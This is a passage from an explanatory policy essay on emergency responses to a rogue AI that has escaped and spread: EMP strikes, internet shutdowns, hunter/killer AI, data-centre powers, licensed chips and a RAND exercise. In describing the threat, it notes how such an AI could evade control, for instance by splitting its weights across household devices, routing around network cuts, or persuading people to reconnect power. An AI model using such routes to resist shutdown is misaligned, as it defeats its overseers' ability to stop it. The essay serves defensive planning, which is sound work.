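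Missing a few copies can undo the whole effort. If the authorities stop 99 per cent of 10,000 copies and the remaining 100 double in number every day, there will be 10,000 again within a week.

The size of the best models limits this kind of spread. They need many specialised chips, which most computers lack, so the authorities would have fewer places to search. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* describes a hypothetical way around this limit. An AI could split its weights among many household devices and leave a small program to reassemble them once the news suggests that the emergency is over, though the reassembled model would run extremely slowly.

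Vermeer considers only the most extreme case, an AI that has spread or is about to spread around the world and threatens people on a large scale. He assumes it could survive without humans to maintain its machines. Nobody has shown that any existing system could do this.

### Nuclear explosions in space

One last-resort option would be to explode a nuclear weapon high above the Earth to try to destroy the computers on which the rogue AI runs. The explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse. The fastest part of the pulse induces high voltages in wires and can destroy the electronics connected to them.

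The pulse's electric field peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to induce 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long, which could ruin a small component. But a building with metal walls and no windows reduces the field to a tenth of its strength, and many devices have some protection against static electricity. Large data centres may be among the better-shielded buildings. Vermeer thinks nobody can know how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

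Each explosion also covers a limited area. To produce the strongest field on the ground, the weapon must explode less than 100 kilometres up. The field then exceeds three-quarters of its peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The explosions would have to be spaced out, because the atmosphere needs an unknown time to recover after each one.

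The slower part of the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion can wreck power lines and transformers. Hospitals, water pumps and refrigerators could lose power, while the AI might survive in shielded machines or restore itself from backups. People would then have to fight it without much of their own computing and communications. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of an attack and retaliate.

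It is hard to find a situation in which a last-resort option would be the best choice. If the authorities know which data centres the AI is using, they can cut the power to them. Otherwise, they have to target almost every data centre.

### Shutting down the internet

Cutting the internet could stop a rogue AI from copying itself to new machines and prevent existing copies from working together, but it would not destroy the AI. Vermeer describes three methods, which governments could combine.

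| Method | What the authorities would have to control | Why the AI might still communicate |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the routes that networks announce to each other | Nearly all of the largest network operators, most of them probably outside the United States | It might set up routes through smaller or private networks |
| Disable the domain name system, which translates names into numerical addresses | The 12 organisations that run the system's 13 root servers | It could use the numerical addresses directly |
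| Disconnect exchange points and undersea cables | More than 1,000 exchange points and about 600 cables | Satellites, private cables and connections within countries would remain |

The internet is made up of separate networks, each of which announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach. The first method is for all the largest operators to withdraw these announcements at once, which would make nearly the whole internet unreachable. However, monitoring systems would detect such a large change and might reverse it automatically.

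The domain name system is an easier target for the American government, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its root servers have their headquarters in the United States. The others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Many networks keep local copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day after the root servers were shut down. Domain names exist mainly because people find numerical addresses hard to remember, so losing them would probably hurt people more than it would hurt a capable AI.

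Physically disconnecting the internet would be the most robust method, but disconnecting all of it would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, which Vermeer considers impossible in the time available. However, traffic is concentrated enough that cutting the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most of it.

Even a partial disruption could be useful because model weights are large files. If a model's weights take up one terabyte, copying them takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, but more than nine days at 10 megabits a second. The AI could still exchange short messages over the slower connection, so the slowdown would hinder copying much more than coordination.

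All three methods leave existing copies running. Somebody would have to find and remove them, and organise the search without the internet.

### What an outage would cost

Governments have often cut off the internet within their own borders. In January 2011, during mass protests, Egypt's government disconnected almost the whole country for five days. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, estimated the direct cost at $90 million at least, or about $18 million a day. That is about 22 cents a day for each of Egypt's roughly 80 million people. At the same rate, a worldwide outage would cost 8 billion people about $1.8 billion a day, less than 1 per cent of what the world produces in a day.

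The true figure would be far higher. The OECD's estimate covered the lost revenue of telecoms and internet companies but left out most of the effect on other businesses. Egypt in 2011 also relied on the internet much less than a rich country does now. And the rest of the world was still online, so Egypt's foreign banks, suppliers and customers could keep working.

The harm also grows faster the longer an outage lasts. On the first day, a supermarket that cannot take card payments can accept cash and sell what is on its shelves. After several days, it may have no change, no way to order food and no delivery schedule. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* warns that an outage of only a few days could cause severe shortages, including of medicines. Vermeer adds that financial systems, traffic control and the control systems of power and water plants now depend on the internet. Egypt's five-day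 shutdown is therefore a poor guide to the effects of a five-day global outage, and an even poorer guide to those of a five-week one.

### AI against AI

Specialised AI would do less damage if it worked. Vermeer describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. "Hunter/killer" AI would search for copies of the rogue system and delete them. Both would have to break into computers, as the rogue AI presumably had done.

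Digital vermin would need to modify themselves fast enough to survive the rogue AI's attempts to remove them. They would also compete with legitimate programs, and could slow or stop a hospital's records system, for example. Ideally they would contain a kill switch for use after the emergency, but Vermeer treats it as optional because the rogue AI might discover and use it. A government that left it out would release self-copying software that it could not stop.

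A hunter/killer would have to be powerful enough to defeat the rogue AI but still obey people. These requirements may conflict, because every restriction that keeps it under control could also put it at a disadvantage. But its operators could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power from scattered machines.

Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other two options, though nobody has built one for this purpose. He suggests using them first, then restricting the internet to limit further spread, with nuclear explosions as a last resort. The tools come before the internet restrictions because a hunter/killer tool needs the network to reach its targets.

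### Containment and removal

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* distinguishes between containing an AI and removing it. Containment cuts off what the AI needs to operate, such as data centres, networks and power. The authorities must remove the AI before they restore these, because any surviving copy could start spreading again. In the worst case, they might have to replace infected hardware or leave networks disconnected indefinitely. The paper therefore recommends using hunter/killer AI mainly for removal.

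The paper sorts containment measures into three classes. They differ according to whether an AI is deliberately resisting people or several systems have got out of control by accident, for instance by competing for the same resources.

| Class | Against an AI that resists | Against an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring and isolation of particular systems | Automatic kill switches and human approval of important steps |
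| 1 | Shutdown of networks and denial of computing power | Emergency shutdowns by regulators and separation of national networks |
| 2 | Shutdown of power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

Class 0 measures affect at most one data centre. Class 2 measures would probably disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people, and the paper reserves them for cases in which humanity is about to lose control altogether. For accidents, it favours automatic circuit breakers that can be reset quickly, like those on stock exchanges. It generally advises against automatic circuit breakers for Class 2 measures, because a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe.

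The paper proposes that each class of measure should become available when the incident has done about as much damage as the measure would do. This is a poor threshold, because a shutdown can prevent only future damage. An incident that has cost $50 billion and is nearly over may not justify a $20 billion shutdown, but one that has cost $1 billion and is doubling every day probably does. Officials therefore need to forecast future damage as well as estimate the damage so far, although the estimate is much easier to agree on.

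### Emergency powers over data centres

The most practical Class 1 measure is to shut down particular data centres or groups of machines. This needs no new technology, and advanced AI depends heavily on them. Vermeer left this measure out of his analysis because it is local, so his pessimism does not apply to it. He expects prior agreements between countries to allow local and national responses that are more effective than any global action by one government.

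For this to work, a government would need, in advance, a current list of large data centres and a contact at each who could act at any hour. The operators would need records of which customer was using which machines, or they would have to shut down every customer. The government would also need a legal power to give the order, such as the one proposed in the British amendment.

A single country's powers end at its border, and there may be no list of the computers running the AI. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* warns that a sophisticated AI may have spread to consumer devices that the authorities cannot easily target. The authorities would also have to act quickly, because the AI could start copying itself elsewhere when the first data centre goes offline.

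Thierer's worry about political abuse applies more strongly here, because a data centre may host newspapers, opposition parties and messaging services alongside AI models. Requiring the order to name particular machines and expire within days would reduce the risk of abuse, but would also make the power less useful against an AI that keeps moving between machines.

### Chips that run only with a licence

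The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed building controls into the chips that data centres use for AI (CNAS, 2024). A chip would check for a valid, digitally signed licence and refuse to work without one. The authorities would stop a chip by declining to renew its licence, without having to get a command through to a machine that a rogue AI controlled.

How quickly authorities can stop AI chips by withholding licences depends on how long each licence lasts. If licences last 30 days and expire on evenly spread dates, half the chips will still be running 15 days after the authorities stop issuing them. With one-day licences, every chip would stop within a day, but a day-long fault at the licensing office would also stop every licensed chip in the world.

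CNAS suggests starting with exported chips, whose built-in software could enforce a simple version of the licence. Stronger protection needs new hardware, because an attacker with physical access to a chip might get around the software by disabling a single component. One design would give each chip thousands of small security circuits that check the licence separately and can each block essential operations. A rogue AI would probably struggle to tamper with such a chip without robots or human helpers.

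By one estimate, the more advanced mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use, or five and a half to eight years in total. Older chips without the mechanism would still work, and chips from a country that stayed out of the scheme would not need a licence. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports CNAS's view that the countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate so that all of these chips had the mechanism.

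Whoever issues the licences could switch off a rival company's AI, or another country's. A thief who stole the signing key could keep a rogue AI running or demand a ransom from everyone else. Requiring any three of five governments to renew a licence together reduces both dangers, because no single government can stop the chips and a thief needs three keys. But in an emergency, three governments would have to agree to withhold renewal.

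Security hardware need not serve a government. In a later paper, CNAS (2024) cites the Secure Enclave in Apple's iPhones, which accepts only legitimate software and so helps to deter theft. The usual historical warning is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency designed in the 1990s to encrypt calls while leaving the government a way to listen in. It failed commercially, partly because people did not want a device with a key the government could use. Foreign buyers may feel the same about chips that stop working if the US government withholds a licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests chip licensing where the risks justify it or the users are less trusted, but less trusted users have the strongest reasons to look for other chips.

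### How ready governments are

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the results of an exercise that RAND ran four times in 2025, in which people played the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. The players first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the scenario, they learned that the attackers were AI agents that had spread around the world and were taking over factories.

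In every run, the players wanted to shut down the affected systems but thought the government was poorly equipped to do so. They did not know which systems were most at risk, which could be switched off separately, or how a shutdown would affect the people who relied on them. They asked for targeted shutdowns, arranged with the companies that make and run the equipment, and for backups for finance, food and health care. In two runs, players worried about how putting shutdown switches in so many products would affect security and civil rights.

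The players struggled most with deciding who had attacked. They would have treated an attack by China as an act of war and prepared for conflict around Taiwan. If the attacker was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before it could spread. They could hardly do both, so they asked for a channel to Beijing to be set up in advance for discussing a rogue AI. They also identified a few measures that made sense whoever was responsible, including isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

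Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and about two-thirds were analysts from RAND and similar organisations. RAND also wrote the scenario, so the exercise gives no evidence that such an attack is likely. It gives better evidence of what officials would lack during an attack, because players in different runs kept asking for the same things.

Other research finds gaps too. Somani and colleagues report that AI companies have no consistent approach to escalating a risk, and that ordinary defences such as firewalls may not contain a rogue AI. They recommend that governments track computing resources, which would help produce the list of data centres. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that policymakers lack a shared, usable definition of loss of control. CNAS (2025) found that the American government's AI Action Plan did not specify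 who would have the authority to carry out parts of it.

According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), a Chinese national standards committee issued a guide to emergencies in generative AI services in September 2025, and the Chinese government classes AI security incidents alongside natural disasters. Such a guide mainly helps when somebody is running the service, and a model that has copied itself may have no operator.

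Earlier warning would help in any of these cases. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers report incidents to a government agency within 24 hours, compared with 15 days under the AI Kill Switch Act. The agency could then coordinate containment while most copies were still on identifiable machines.

### Is it worth planning for?

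These scenarios require an AI to pursue a dangerous goal, escape its developer, spread without detection and survive without human help. A sceptic can reasonably object that these are too many unlikely things to happen together. If each had a 1 in 10 chance and they were independent, the combined chance would be 1 in 10,000. But they are probably not independent, since an AI capable enough to escape is also more likely to be capable of hiding and surviving. The combined chance could therefore be much higher, though nobody can calculate it with confidence.

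In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) observes that much of the thinking about AI's future has focused on extremes, from human extinction to great abundance. He expects more ordinary AI accidents, costing millions to billions of dollars each, to become common, and argues that countries could gain an advantage by managing them well. Such accidents are already happening, so most of the money is better spent on managing them.

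The usual reply is that emergency planners do not wait until they know how likely a disaster is. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) draws on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where experts prepare for threats without knowing their exact form or timing. But whether a particular plan is worth its cost still depends on how likely the disaster is. Suppose a plan costs $50 million a year and would prevent 1 per cent of the damage from a $100 trillion catastrophe. It is worth buying if the yearly chance of the catastrophe is above 1 in 20,000. As with shutdown itself, this calculation does not help someone who thinks the possible damage is unlimited.

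Other people doubt the value of planning for the opposite reason: they think an AI far more intelligent than humans would defeat any plan. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that even such an AI would be bound by the laws of physics and the limits of computation. For example, no software can reconnect a power line that a person has physically disconnected. The AI might still persuade the person to reconnect it, so physical switches protect against deception only if the people who control them are hard to deceive.

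The case for preparing is strongest when the preparations have other uses. Backup systems for hospitals and payments, secure communications and a list of data centres would also help after an ordinary cyberattack, and some would help after a solar storm that damaged the power grid. A government could justify these even if it thought a rogue AI very unlikely. This argument does not apply to digital vermin, which would have few other legitimate uses and could themselves escape control.
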